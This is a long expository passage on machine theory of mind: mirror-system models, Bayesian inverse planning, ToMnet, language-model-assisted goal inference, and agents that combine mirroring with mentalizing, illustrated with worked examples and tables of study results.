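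Collecting such recordings is slow, while videos of people using their hands are plentiful, so much of the research in 2025 and 2026 has tried to use these videos as well. However, the videos contain no robot commands. Some systems track the person's hands and convert their positions into targets for the robot's gripper, as Vince does with wrists. Others train a kind of inverse model, a network that infers which action led from one video frame to the next, and may pair it with a forward model that predicts the next frame. These models are mainly used to turn video into training material. They aren't compared to find which one best explains what a person in front of the robot is doing.

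Mirror designs were already in the minority by 2021. *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, a review published that year, reported that most programs for recognising people's activities and goals used standard methods from artificial intelligence, while brain-inspired ones appeared especially in research on robots that interact with people. The review argued for trying brain-inspired methods because standard ones struggled with ambiguity, incomplete information and unfamiliar actions.

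Wolpert and colleagues gave more specific reasons to prefer the biological design, MOSAIC, to hidden Markov models, a statistical method for recognising sequences that was then common in speech recognition. They argued that controllers produce people's gestures and speech, so a model with controllers should represent these actions better. They also argued that human brains are alike, so Anna's own motor system should be a better model of Ben's than an arbitrary network would be. The second argument is good for Anna but much weaker for a robot, whose motor system is nothing like Ben's.

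Sadeghipour and Kopp objected that hidden Markov models usually needed to see a whole movement before they could classify it, while Vince could respond partway through. This was an advantage at the time, but current networks can also process video frame by frame. Neither group tested the rival method on the same movements, so their arguments remain untested.

The better case for the design today is that it needs few demonstrations and is easy to inspect. Vince learned a gesture from one demonstration and could perform it straight away, and its designers could see which stored gesture was the best match at any moment. Large networks typically need many demonstrations, and it is hard to tell how they reach their answers. To find out whether these differences matter in practice, researchers would have to give both kinds of robot the same demonstrations and compare how well they copied new people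 and new tasks.

A network might also develop something like mirror neurons without anyone designing them. Borenstein and Ruppin simulated populations of 200 simple networks over 2,000 generations, keeping those that acted most successfully in a world with a teacher. The best networks learned to imitate the teacher, and some of their units were active both when the network saw an action and when it performed that action.

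Finding such units in a robot would not show that they did the copying. Oztop and colleagues note that monkeys have mirror neurons but are not natural imitators. In one experiment, researchers temporarily inactivated the part of area F5 that contains mirror neurons, and the monkeys could still grasp, but more slowly. The network that Guglielmi and colleagues fitted to macaque recordings also can't show whether such units produce copying, because it was not required to copy anything.

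### Actions that no model fits

A system that recognises actions by comparing them with its own has trouble with actions it can't perform. The weighting formula hides this problem because the weights add up to 1 even if every model is wrong. Suppose Ben opens his hand 15 cm to lift the cup by its rim. The whole-hand model predicted 9 cm and the precision model 5 cm, so their errors are 6 cm and 10 cm. With equal priors and the same spread as before, the whole-hand model gets a weight of more than 0.999 despite its large error.

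The robot therefore also needs to check whether even the best model fits well enough. Vince treats a gesture as new if the average fit of its best match is below 70% of the maximum, a threshold that Sadeghipour and Kopp chose by trial. When the person first made the flat-surface gesture, one of the waves got the highest weight, but its fit was only 29%. Vince then broke the movement into strokes and stored them as a new program. Similarly, when no controller in Demiris's system reaches a high confidence, the system picks out representative postures from the demonstration and builds a controller that moves through them.

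Both methods can teach an agent only actions that its body can perform. Vince can learn any path its wrists can follow, but a robot waiter on wheels cannot model Ben tripping on a rug. People don't seem to depend on mirroring alone in such cases. One-year-olds who could not jump still had expectations about a jumping circle. According to Oztop and colleagues' 2013 review, people who watch an action they could not perform seem to use mentalizing areas as well.

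### One movement, several intentions

The purpose of a familiar movement can be unclear, as with Ben's reach for the cup. According to *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons*, Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod concluded that a mirror system driven only by visual input could not infer the right intention in such cases.

The formula shows why. Suppose the robot waiter has seen Ben stacking plates, and gives clearing the table a prior of 0.8 and drinking a prior of 0.2. If both intentions predict the same reach, their errors are equal, so the weights after the reach are still the same as the priors, 0.8 and 0.2.

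The predictive-coding account of the mirror system centres on this idea. It describes the brain as a series of levels, each of which predicts the activity of the level below. A guess about Ben's intention predicts a goal, the goal predicts a movement, and the movement predicts what Anna will see. When a prediction is wrong, the error passes back up and changes the guess, and this repeats until the errors at all levels are as small as possible. MOSAIC needs an inverse model to get from a movement to a command, whereas predictive coding adjusts the guess until the forward predictions fit. Context can then distinguish between intentions that predict the same movement. If Ben has been stacking plates, the guess that he is clearing the table leaves less unexplained than the guess that he wants a drink.

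The main support for this account is that mirror neurons respond to more than the sight of a movement. Besides the cells that fired when a screen hid the end of a grasp, *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons* describes cells whose activity varied with the observer's viewpoint or with value, and cells that fired with no visual input. These findings show that other parts of the brain influence mirror neurons, as predictive coding requires, but not that this influence takes the form of predictions about someone's intentions.

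The account also has to explain why Anna doesn't copy everything she sees. If the same cells predict how a grasp looks and how it feels, watching Ben grasp a cup should make her brain expect the feeling of grasping, and in this theory people move by making such expectations come true. *Reflections on agranular architecture* proposes that the brain changes how much weight it gives to mismatches between the feeling it expects from her arm and the feeling it gets. The weight is high when she acts, so her arm moves to remove the mismatches, and low when she watches, so her arm stays still. A robot built on MOSAIC gets the same result more simply, by sending its commands to the predictors and not to the motors.

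Predictive coding explains how context could change Anna's guess, but an engineer still has to provide the possible intentions and decide how likely each one is in each setting. The robot's camera can detect stacked plates, but not Ben's belief that there is still coffee in his cup.

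## How can a machine infer goals and beliefs from behaviour?

Ben's actions are evidence of what he believes about his coffee. If a robot waiter has a model of how people's goals and beliefs lead them to act, it can work backwards from an action to the goals and beliefs that would have produced it. This method, called inverse planning, gives mathematical form to an expectation that even one-year-olds seem to have, that others will take an efficient route to their goal.

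### Planning in reverse

The robot starts with an ordinary planner, which works out how well each possible action serves a given goal. People do not always choose the best action, so the model makes better actions more probable without making them certain:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and at high values the person almost never makes a mistake. Bayes' rule then turns the model round:

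P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior. The result is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the robot has seen the actions.

Suppose someone is in a street with a café 4 steps to the left and a library 6 steps to the right. Let the value of a step be minus the remaining distance to the goal, and let β be 1. If the walker wants the café, a step left leaves 3 steps to go and a step right leaves 5, so the chance of a step left is e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), or 0.88. If the walker wants the library, a step left leaves 7 and a step right leaves 5, so the chance of a step left is 0.12.

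If the two goals were equally likely at the start, one step left raises the probability of the café to 0.88. Each step left multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so a second step raises the probability to 0.98.

This calculation assumes that the walker knows where both places are. Now allow a 20% chance that the walker has swapped them in mind. The observer has four possibilities to consider instead of two:

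| The walker wants | The walker thinks it is | Before any step | After one step left | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | On the left (correct) | 0.400 | 0.705 | 0.786 |
| Café | On the right (mistaken) | 0.100 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| Library | On the right (correct) | 0.400 | 0.095 | 0.014 |
| Library | On the left (mistaken) | 0.100 | 0.176 | 0.196 |
| Café, in total | | 0.500 | 0.728 | 0.789 |

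The probability that the walker wants the café is now 0.73 after one step and 0.79 after two. Further steps left never raise it above 0.80, because behaviour alone cannot distinguish an odd goal from a false belief. The steps soon rule out walkers who would have gone right, but a walker who wants the café and knows the way behaves exactly like one who wants the library and is mistaken, so the odds between them stay at their initial 4 to 1.

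Ben's reach for his empty cup is ambiguous in the same way, since he may want to wash it or to drink the coffee he thinks is still in it. The robot can choose between these explanations if it noted that Ben was out of the room when Anna drank the coffee. It can also wait until he looks into the cup. If he then puts it down, he probably wanted the drink.

### How closely the models match people

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people's judgements follow this calculation. Participants watched a dot move through simple mazes towards one of three marked places and rated how likely each place was to be its goal. They were told that the dot was an intelligent alien. Because the model assumed that the alien knew the whole maze, it did not need to represent the alien's beliefs.

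Baker and colleagues compared three versions of inverse planning with a simple rule based only on the dot's latest movement. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Judging the goal partway (16 people) | Judging an earlier goal in hindsight (16 people) | Predicting a new route (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
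| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

People also considered routes the dot had not taken. In some mazes, a wall stood between the dot and its possible goals, and a gap in the wall gave a short cut to one goal, B. When the dot went round the wall, people thought B less likely than they did when the wall had no gap. If the dot then turned towards B, they quickly changed their minds. The model accounted for this by treating the turn as a change of goal.

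In the first task, the simple rule did almost as well as the best planner because the dot was heading straight for its goal on most trials, so the two gave the same answer. They differed mainly when the latest steps were ambiguous and the earlier ones were not. The third task is much better evidence for planning. Participants saw an alien repeatedly pass through the same out-of-the-way spot and had to predict its route from a new starting point, which they could not do from its latest movement alone.

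However, a different version of the planner performed best on the third task, so the experiments support inverse planning in general more strongly than any one account of the goals people attribute. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) extended the approach to social goals, such as helping another agent up a hill or getting in its way.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added beliefs to what a model infers from behaviour. In its example, a hungry student leaves the office and sees a Korean food truck. The student walks past it and round a building to look at the other parking space, finds a Lebanese truck there, turns back and eats at the Korean one. Most people conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, although no Mexican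 truck appears in the scene.

To reach this conclusion, the model multiplies four terms:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

From right to left, the terms cover what the student initially believed and wanted, what the student can see from where they stand, how seeing it changes their beliefs, and how they then act. The café example lacked the third step. Once the student can see the far space, they can no longer be mistaken about what is there, so turning back must reveal a preference.

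Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenes. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the path of someone looking for the best food cart and had to work out where the three carts stood. Baker and colleagues also tested models with one part removed, and a model that used only movement cues, such as walking towards a truck.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Where the carts were |
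|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing beliefs also made the model worse at inferring desires, as the café example would suggest, because an observer who ignores mistaken beliefs has to explain every act by what the person wants. The movement cues predicted people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but they needed five weights fitted to those ratings, and most of their predictions fell into two clusters. They were also much worse at predicting the other two judgements.

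The researchers generated 78 scenes for the first experiment and left out five in which the path made no sense for a rational agent. That is reasonable when testing a model of rational agents, but it means the high correlations don't show how people, or the model, interpret irrational behaviour.

### What it costs

The number of hypotheses grows quickly with the number of objects and places. Three carts in three places, two of which might be open or closed, made 24 possible worlds, and the model had to work out a plan for each. Ten objects that could each be in any of five places make almost ten million possible worlds, and a person may be unsure which one is real. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that optimal planning for an agent with a partial view is intractable in general, although approximate methods can handle problems with millions of states. Bianco and Ognibene (2019), in *Transferring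 Adaptive Theory of Mind to social robots*, judged the model too demanding for a robot to use directly during an interaction.

A machine can save computation by inferring goals and beliefs only approximately. The survey *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) describes one such method, which keeps a few separate belief states and switches between them according to how surprising the observed behaviour is.

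Inference takes even more computation when the observed agent is also modelling other minds, unlike the student in the food-truck scenes, who was not thinking about the observer. To infer what Ben thinks Anna believes, a robot has to consider, for each belief Ben might hold about the table, each belief he might attribute to her. With ten possibilities at every level, one level gives 10 combinations, two give 100 and three give 1,000. In the standard mathematical treatment, an agent's belief covers the state of the world together with the other agent's goal and lower-level belief, and the modeller has to stop the nesting at some chosen depth.

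A wrong assumption about rationality is harder to notice, because the calculation still produces a confident answer. Suppose the walker in the street is distracted, with a β of 0.1 instead of 1. When heading for the café, this walker steps left only 55% of the time. After two steps left, the probability that the walker is heading for the café should be 0.60, but an observer who assumes a β of 1 will calculate 0.98.

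A designer can lower β to allow for distraction, but the model then learns more slowly from people who are not distracted. In the maze experiments, the model with one fixed goal fitted people's ratings best at a β of only 0.5, because it could explain a detour only as noise. The model in which goals could change used a β of 2. A low β can therefore mean that the model lacks the right goals rather than that the person is erratic.

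No value of β accounts for errors that always go in the same direction. If the walker likes to take the long route to the library, past the café, every step towards the café strengthens the wrong conclusion that it is the goal. People often make such errors, as when Anna forgets that Ben does not know about the coffee. A robot that assumed she was fully rational might infer from her silence that she wanted Ben to be disappointed.

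Baker and colleagues suggest that people also overestimate how rational others are, at least outside simple tasks such as walking to food. A model that matches human judgements perfectly could therefore be wrong about how people behave.

### Learning to model other agents

An engineer can avoid choosing a model of rationality by letting a neural network learn how agents behave. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built a system called ToMnet from three networks:

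- The character net reads an agent's behaviour in past episodes and summarises it as a list of numbers, which comes to reflect what the agent likes and how it tends to act.
- The mental state net reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, along with the character summary, and produces a second list.
- The prediction net combines both lists with the current scene. It predicts the agent's next step, the object it will end up taking and the places it will visit.

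Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet's three networks together on many different agents. ToMnet learned what the agents had in common and how to characterise a new one from a few observations. The agents lived in gridworlds, small mazes of squares with walls and coloured objects. For the simplest agents, which moved at random but favoured some directions, ToMnet's predictions came close to those Bayes' rule would give.

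A harder test used agents that were themselves neural networks. Some could not see the maze, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on another 120. It distinguished the three types without being told that they existed. It also divided the agents without memory into two groups the researchers had not known about, one that followed the left-hand wall and one that followed the right.

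The false-belief test used agents that could see only a five-by-five patch around themselves. Each agent saw its favourite object, a blue square, but had to reach a star before going back for it. When it stepped on the star, the objects sometimes swapped places. An agent that saw the swap became much less likely to turn back towards the square's old location, while one that didn't see it was as likely to turn back as before.

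ToMnet, which received the whole maze as input, predicted both patterns, even when its training data contained no swaps. But it did not learn a sharp limit to what the agents could see, and it overestimated how much distant swaps would influence them.

ToMnet therefore passed a version of the test by function, but it need not have represented any beliefs. It might have learned that distant objects have little effect on an agent's next step, which would produce the same predictions, including the soft limit. The same doubt applies to toddlers, who may track only what a person has seen. Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that the ability ToMnet showed can arise from watching competent agents that see only part of their world, and did not credit any special feature of the design.

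Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version of ToMnet to infer what agents believed. The agents reported where they thought each object was, and ToMnet learned to predict these reports from behaviour alone. They point out that training this way requires access to other agents' beliefs, which people rarely give. The reports also had no influence on what the agents did.

ToMnet avoids some of the problems with inverse planning. Once trained, it makes predictions without searching through plans, and it can learn systematic mistakes if the agents in its training data make them. But its accuracy depends heavily on those agents. A ToMnet trained on one population of random agents predicted other populations less well, and a robot waiter trained on sober diners might do badly with drunk ones. ToMnet also had a view from above and never had to act. Bianco and Ognibene note that a robot cannot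 always observe everyone's situation and actions. A robot waiter that did not see Anna drink the coffee would have the same false belief as Ben.

### Joining language models to Bayesian inference

Both methods work in small worlds specified in advance. Language models contain some information about almost any everyday situation, so researchers have used them to supply the hypotheses and probabilities that Bayes' rule requires.

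*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a system in which a language model generates goals a person might have and estimates how likely the person would be to take each possible action given each goal. After the person acts, the system uses ordinary arithmetic to update the probability of each goal.

They tested it on a relative of the food-truck task, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Someone looking for lunch walks through several rooms until the Japanese restaurant is visible, then turns back and eats at the Chinese restaurant. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the person seems to like Japanese food best and Chinese second. If it is open, the person seems to have no firm preference. Every method had to assign probabilities to the same 20 hypotheses, so a uniform guess would give each one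 5%.

| Method | Japanese closed: belief in "Japanese first, then Chinese, then Mexican" | Japanese open: belief in three hypotheses of weak or no fixed preference |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with Bayes' rule | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| Language model told to reason in steps | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| ReAct (repeated reasoning) | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Reflexion (reviews its own answers) | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| Language model asked directly | 1.2% | 12.6% |

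When the restaurant was closed, three of the four methods without a separate Bayesian step assigned the right hypothesis a lower probability than an even split across the hypotheses would have. ReAct and Reflexion raised the probability that the person preferred Chinese food, because the walk ended at a place serving it. The model in which the agent always knows the truth makes the same mistake, because it infers desires from actions and ignores what the person could not have known. The hybrid did far better, but it still assigned the right hypothesis a probability of only 48.4%.

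A person still had to choose which variables to model, in this case preferences and beliefs about opening times. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automated this choice. A language model reads a story and a question and proposes which variables to include, such as the person's goal, belief or observation. It suggests a few possible values for each, discards the implausible ones and estimates the probabilities that link the rest. If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds another variable or looks further back in the story. Zhang and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks.

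AutoToM scores each model by the certainty of its answer minus a penalty for each mental variable. Relying on certainty is risky. In the café example, the model without the walker's beliefs gave its answer 98% probability after two steps, while the model with them gave 79%. The score would favour the first model, which is simpler and more certain, even if one walker in five really did believe the places were swapped. AutoToM avoids this error only if the language model includes the belief in its first proposal.

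Researchers have put similar designs into agents that have to work with a partner. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that builds a structure with a person whose target it cannot see. For each possible target, a language model predicts what the person would do and compares the prediction with what the person has done, so the robot does not have to compute a best plan for every target. The robot uses the resulting probabilities of the targets to plan and to decide what to say, and it treats the person's replies as further evidence.

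*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) uses inverse planning to infer which of a known set of skills a teammate is currently using. It takes its prior from the skills the teammate has already completed and assumes the skill stays the same over a short run of steps, which keeps the calculation small. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) replaces the explicit calculation with a trained network. A language model encodes what a person saw and did, and the network uses this encoding to estimate the probability that the person holds each of a set of yes-or-no beliefs.

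The case for keeping Bayes' rule outside the language model has weakened since Gelpí and colleagues tested GPT-4o. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that current models still violate the rule when they answer without reasoning first. With reasoning, they come close to the exact answer across ten pieces of evidence, and if they can also run code, they can handle problems that have no exact formula. Neither of the paper's two tasks involved inferring goals or beliefs, but that inference uses the same arithmetic.

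Bayes' rule cannot correct a bad estimate. If a language model misestimates how likely a hungry person is to walk past an open restaurant, the error carries through to the answer, wherever the calculation takes place. The hypotheses matter just as much, because any hypothesis the language model doesn't generate gets no probability.

Another advantage of a separate model of the partner is that it lasts. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, note that a language model may give a plausible account of someone's intentions but not keep to it, or not revise it properly when new evidence arrives. They propose that language models suggest interpretations while an explicit record stores the evidence for each one and how uncertain it is. People could then inspect the record for contradictions. Such partner models used to take a great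 deal of engineering. Language models may now reduce that work, but someone still has to check what they propose.

### Cuzzolin's definition

These systems differ so much that it is fair to ask what they have in common. Cuzzolin proposed a formal definition in June 2026, arguing that researchers had been building partial solutions to a problem nobody had properly stated. In its second and simpler form, the definition has two parts:

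f(τ): agents → models

m(t): environments → insights

The process f takes an agent, or a class of agents, and returns a model m of how that agent thinks. The model takes the scene at time t and returns "insights", which may include what the agent intends, feels or will do next. The symbol τ shows that f itself changes as the observer gains experience.

ToMnet fits this definition quite well, since its character net does much of what f does and its other two networks do much of what m does. In the food-truck model, researchers wrote most of m by hand. The definition covers both models but gives no reason to prefer either, because it specifies the inputs and outputs but not what would make an insight correct.

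Cuzzolin's eight principles are more demanding. Among other things, they require the machine to keep learning throughout its life, handle nested beliefs, represent its uncertainty and seek new evidence when several explanations fit. In the case of the walker in the street, a robot could get that evidence by asking.

The second principle is that an observer should start by simulating itself when it meets a stranger. This draws on research suggesting that children first apply their own reasoning to other people. Cuzzolin adds that the other agent should be similar enough to the observer. Inverse planning could easily work this way if the robot used its own planner as the model of the person. Cuzzolin knew of no Bayesian system that did so, but Mirsky and colleagues describe a technique that comes close. In goal mirroring, an agent reuses its own planning to generate and compare explanations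 of someone else's behaviour. They warn that the technique's name is not evidence about what mirror neurons do.

The similarity condition matters a lot for robots. If stairs lead left to the café and the only ramp starts on the right, a wheeled robot that consulted its own planner would expect anyone who wanted the café to go right. It would then count a walker's step towards the stairs as evidence that the walker didn't want the café. Self-simulation is a reasonable first guess only if the robot plans with the person's body and effort in place of its own, which already requires some knowledge of people.

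Cuzzolin thinks neuroscience cannot yet strongly guide the design, partly because researchers still disagree about whether the brain has structures specialised for theory of mind, and activity in the areas usually associated with it varies with the task. He also cites the brain-stimulation evidence against a high-level role for mirror areas. He still expects neuroscience to advance further and provide useful evidence.

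His fourth principle, that a machine should combine simulation with hypothesis testing, is hard to reconcile with this judgement. He cites mirror neurons as evidence that people simulate other minds, but mirror areas cannot support that claim if they do only low-level work. The principle has better support from engineering, because a machine can use a planner to generate predictions for each candidate goal and test them with Bayes' rule, however the brain works.

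## What does an agent gain from having both systems?

When Ben traces a circle in the air, a robot waiter has to recognise the shape from his hand movement, and work out whether he is addressing it and how to respond. Mirroring suits the first task and mentalizing the second. Kahl and Kopp gave virtual agents both systems and had pairs of these agents try to agree on a gesture.

The mirroring part is Vince's gesture model, which uses the same stored movements to recognise and perform gestures. The mentalizing part stores beliefs, desires and intentions under the headings "me", "you" and "we". Kahl and Kopp call the "me" and "you" entries first-order mentalizing and the "we" entries second-order. Second-order mentalizing usually means having a belief about what someone else believes about one's own mind, such as Anna's belief that Ben thinks she wants coffee. Kahl and Kopp instead use the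 term for a record of what the agent believes it and its partner share, such as a wish to agree or a gesture they have both understood. An agent could keep this record without any nested beliefs.

### One exchange

In a typical exchange with second-order mentalizing, one agent (the sender) wants to convey a circle to the other (the receiver):

1. The sender looks at the receiver. The receiver infers that the sender wants to communicate, and looks back. Both record a shared intention to communicate.
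2. The sender draws a circle in the air. The receiver's mirroring part compares the movement with the gestures it knows and picks the circle as the likeliest.
3. The receiver records "circle" as the sender's belief. It does this only because the sender's gaze signalled a wish to communicate.
4. The receiver's confidence is above 0.8, the threshold for a good enough understanding, so it nods.
5. The sender can't tell from a nod which gesture the receiver has in mind, so it shakes its head.
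6. The receiver performs the gesture it understood, a circle.
7. The sender recognises the circle and nods. The receiver nods back, and both record that they agree.

Kahl and Kopp wrote the 19 rules behind this behaviour by hand. One rule makes the sender shake its head if the receiver nods before showing what it has understood. A person would probably take that head-shake to mean they had got the gesture wrong. The agents also had less to recognise than people would, because they received gazes, nods and head-shakes as labelled messages.

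### One attempt or several

The agents had learned four gestures from recordings of human movement: a circle, a square, a flat surface and a wave. Kahl and Kopp distorted the movements with 10, 20 or 30% noise and switched second-order mentalizing on or off. They ran each of the six setups 100 times, always with two identical agents and starting with a circle. The receiver's final belief in the right gesture averaged 0.9 with second-order mentalizing and 0.7 without it.

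The standard deviations, 0.27 and 0.45, are close to the largest possible for probabilities with these averages, so most of the values must have been near 0 or 1. This means the receiver usually ended up almost certain. It was right in roughly nine runs out of ten with second-order mentalizing and seven out of ten without.

However, switching on second-order mentalizing also switched on feedback and repair. Without it, a run ended after the sender's first gesture, whereas with it the agents could nod, shake their heads and repeat gestures until both believed they agreed. Almost any agent would do better with several attempts than with one, whether or not it had a concept of "we". A fairer comparison would give the first-order agents a simple rule, such as repeating any gesture they see until the sender nods.

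The experiment also can't show what an agent gains from having both systems, because the agents had both in every run. It does show that the two can divide the work, with the mirroring part identifying the gesture and the mentalizing part deciding what to do about it. Kahl and Kopp say that the agents reached agreement without a script. Nobody wrote out the sequence of nods and repetitions, but it follows from the rules, so the agents did not discover how to repair a misunderstanding.

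Five seconds into a run, the average belief in the right gesture was higher with 30% noise (0.7) than with 10% (0.6), although noisier gestures should be harder to recognise. Kahl and Kopp report the same averages in *Towards a Model of the Interplay of Mentalizing and Mirroring*, also without explaining them. They say they used the last three hand positions before the five-second mark, and their statistics imply 1,200 measurements from 400 runs. Three measurements taken moments apart in the same run are nearly identical, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. If each run counted once, the test statistic would fall from 2.4 to about 1.4, a value that chance often produces, so the reversal may be an accident.

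The agents were also slow to correct mistakes, and Kahl and Kopp describe the error correction as inefficient. A single gesture took up to five seconds, but some exchanges lasted 20 seconds or more as the agents made corrections. Runs with second-order mentalizing ended only when both agents believed they agreed, but in about a tenth of them the receiver probably had the wrong gesture. This could happen if the receiver repeated the wrong gesture and the sender mistook it for a circle.

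### Telling one's own actions from a partner's

These agents took turns, so each one's mirroring part was either watching or performing, never both at once. But people often act at the same time, as when Anna waves back while Ben is still waving. If a robot uses the same stored movement for doing and seeing, activity in its stored wave could mean that the robot is about to wave or that Ben is waving. The robot might then copy Ben without having decided to, or mistake his hand for its own and try to correct a movement it never made. A robot with separate systems for acting and watching would be less likely to make these mistakes, so the need for a self–other distinction comes partly from using the same stored movements for both.

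Kahl and Kopp (2018), in *A Predictive Processing Model of Perception and Action for Self-Other Distinction*, addressed both problems. In their new motor model, strongly predicting a movement is enough to start it. Without some control, the model would copy observed movements, like patients with echopraxia, who imitate other people involuntarily. Kahl and Kopp therefore added an intention signal, and the model performs only the movements that this signal marks.

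To judge whether a movement it sees is its own, the model keeps a running estimate, *a*:

aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + K × (m − aₜ₋₁)

*m* measures how well the observed movement matches the intended one, from 0 to 1. It is the match in shape multiplied by the match in timing, so the right movement at the wrong moment scores low. *K* sets how far the estimate moves at each step, and the model calculates it from its current prediction errors and the precision of its predictions.

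Kahl and Kopp trained the model on handwritten digits, with ten examples of each from a single writer. When the model wrote a 9 and saw the result, the estimate rose quickly to a high value. When it wrote a 1 but Kahl and Kopp showed it a 3, the estimate ended at only 0.2. It rose that far because the two digits begin with similar strokes.

This demonstrates the idea more than it tests it. The program was deterministic, so each case would give the same result every time. Kahl and Kopp also set the intention signal themselves and used false feedback in place of a partner. With a real partner, the formula would be less reliable when both did the same thing at once. If Ben and the robot waved in sync, his wave would match the robot's intended wave in both shape and timing, and the robot would count it as its own.

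A real robot can usually avoid this confusion by checking the commands it has sent and the sensors in its joints. Kahl and Kopp left the joint sensors out of the judgement to see whether vision was enough. *Predictive learning*, a review of such models, describes another robot that had to learn the distinction while interacting with a carer. Its own movements were easier to predict, so the size of its prediction errors could separate the two. At first, though, its vision was blurred like a young infant's, and it could not tell its own hand movements from the carer's. The review suggests that links like those of mirror neurons emerge as a by-product of this learning, which fits the idea that people acquire such links through experience.

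The robot may not even need to predict its movements to distinguish them from those of others. *Distinguishing Self, Other, and Autonomy From Visual Feedback* uses simple correlations between the movements a robot sees. It argues that infants probably make this distinction before they have forward models, because knowing which movements are their own leaves those models with less to learn.

A robot cannot tell from its joint sensors whose belief it is representing, so Kahl and Kopp added mentalizing to their motor model. In their *Modeling reciprocal belief coordination in social interaction based on free energy minimization*, three agents with this model reached common ground in a nonverbal game. In *Social Motorics*, Kahl (2020) reports that simulated agents could also detect and repair false beliefs, but limits the claim to communication "between similar agents".

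### Borrowing a partner's goals

Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp (2021), in *Resonating Minds*, tried the opposite approach and let the partner's goals mix with the agent's own. Their agents played a version of Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen and prepare as many orders as they can in a limited time. Each agent inferred what its partner was trying to do, then adjusted its belief in each of its own possible intentions:

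new belief = own belief + s × (belief about the partner − own belief)

The number *s* is the agent's susceptibility. At 0 the agent ignores its partner, and at 1 it replaces its own intentions with its partner's. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to fetching a plate, and thinks there is a 0.9 probability that its partner intends to fetch one. If *s* is 0.5, the agent's own probability rises to 0.6, and this number doesn't show which part came from the partner. The agent then checks what is possible, and drops the idea if something blocks its way to the plates.

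When both agents knew the orders, borrowing goals hardly improved their scores. When only one knew them, scores fell, but making the other agent susceptible recovered much of the loss in four of the five kitchens. The best teams had a leader that mostly ignored its partner and a more susceptible follower. Two highly susceptible agents did badly, and sometimes completed no orders, because each kept adopting the other's intentions.

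This is a better test of what a partner model adds than the gesture experiment, because setting susceptibility to 0 removes the partner's influence and changes nothing else. It suggests that the main benefit comes when the partner knows something the agent doesn't. The size of the benefit is less certain, because Pöppel and colleagues tried every pair of susceptibilities in steps of 0.1 and reported the best. A designer who had to choose the values in advance would probably gain less.

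They also compared their agents with Bayesian Delegation, a method that explicitly plans which agent should do what. The agents had to make salads in nine scenarios and failed if they took more than 100 steps.

| Agents | Completed | Average steps | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence from the partner | 76% | 71 | 0.02 seconds |
| Best susceptibility for each scenario | 89% | 61 | 0.02 seconds |
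| Bayesian Delegation, full planning | 92% | 37 | 56 seconds |
| Bayesian Delegation, reduced planning | 86% | 51 | 1.3 seconds |

Borrowing goals took far less computation than planning and completed almost as many tasks, but it wasted more steps. For example, one agent might pick up the lettuce while the other picked up the plate. Each would then put its item down for the other, and pick it up again when the other did the same. To avoid this, the agents would have had to consider what their partners would do next. Bielefeld University's *realtime mentalizing* project, which runs until 2027, aims to combine mentalizing with planning fast enough for live cooperation.

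### Partners who are unlike the agent

Pöppel and colleagues' agents assume that a partner thinks as they do. To interpret an action, an agent works out what it would do with each possible intention and expects its partner to do the same 90% of the time. This works well when the partner runs the same program. With a less similar partner, the agent's own mental states may leak into its model of the partner, which Bianco and Ognibene call "quarantine failure".

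This could go wrong with Ben's empty cup. The agents predict a partner's actions from their own view of the kitchen. A robot waiter built the same way would know that Anna had drunk the coffee, so it would expect a thirsty Ben to go to the pot, as it would if it wanted coffee itself. When he reached for the cup instead, it might conclude that he was clearing the table. A highly susceptible robot might then start clearing the table too.

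The robot could avoid this mistake by keeping Ben's beliefs separate from its own. *Theory Of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) describes agents that keep separate records of their own and others' beliefs and goals, and plan with both. Bianco and Ognibene cite a robot by Milliez and colleagues that tracked what its human partner believed and told the person about important things they had missed, but its designers had to supply the possible positions of objects out of sight. Bianco and Ognibene propose, but did not build, a system that combines simulation with reasoning about efficient action, so that one method generates possible explanations and the other helps to choose between them.

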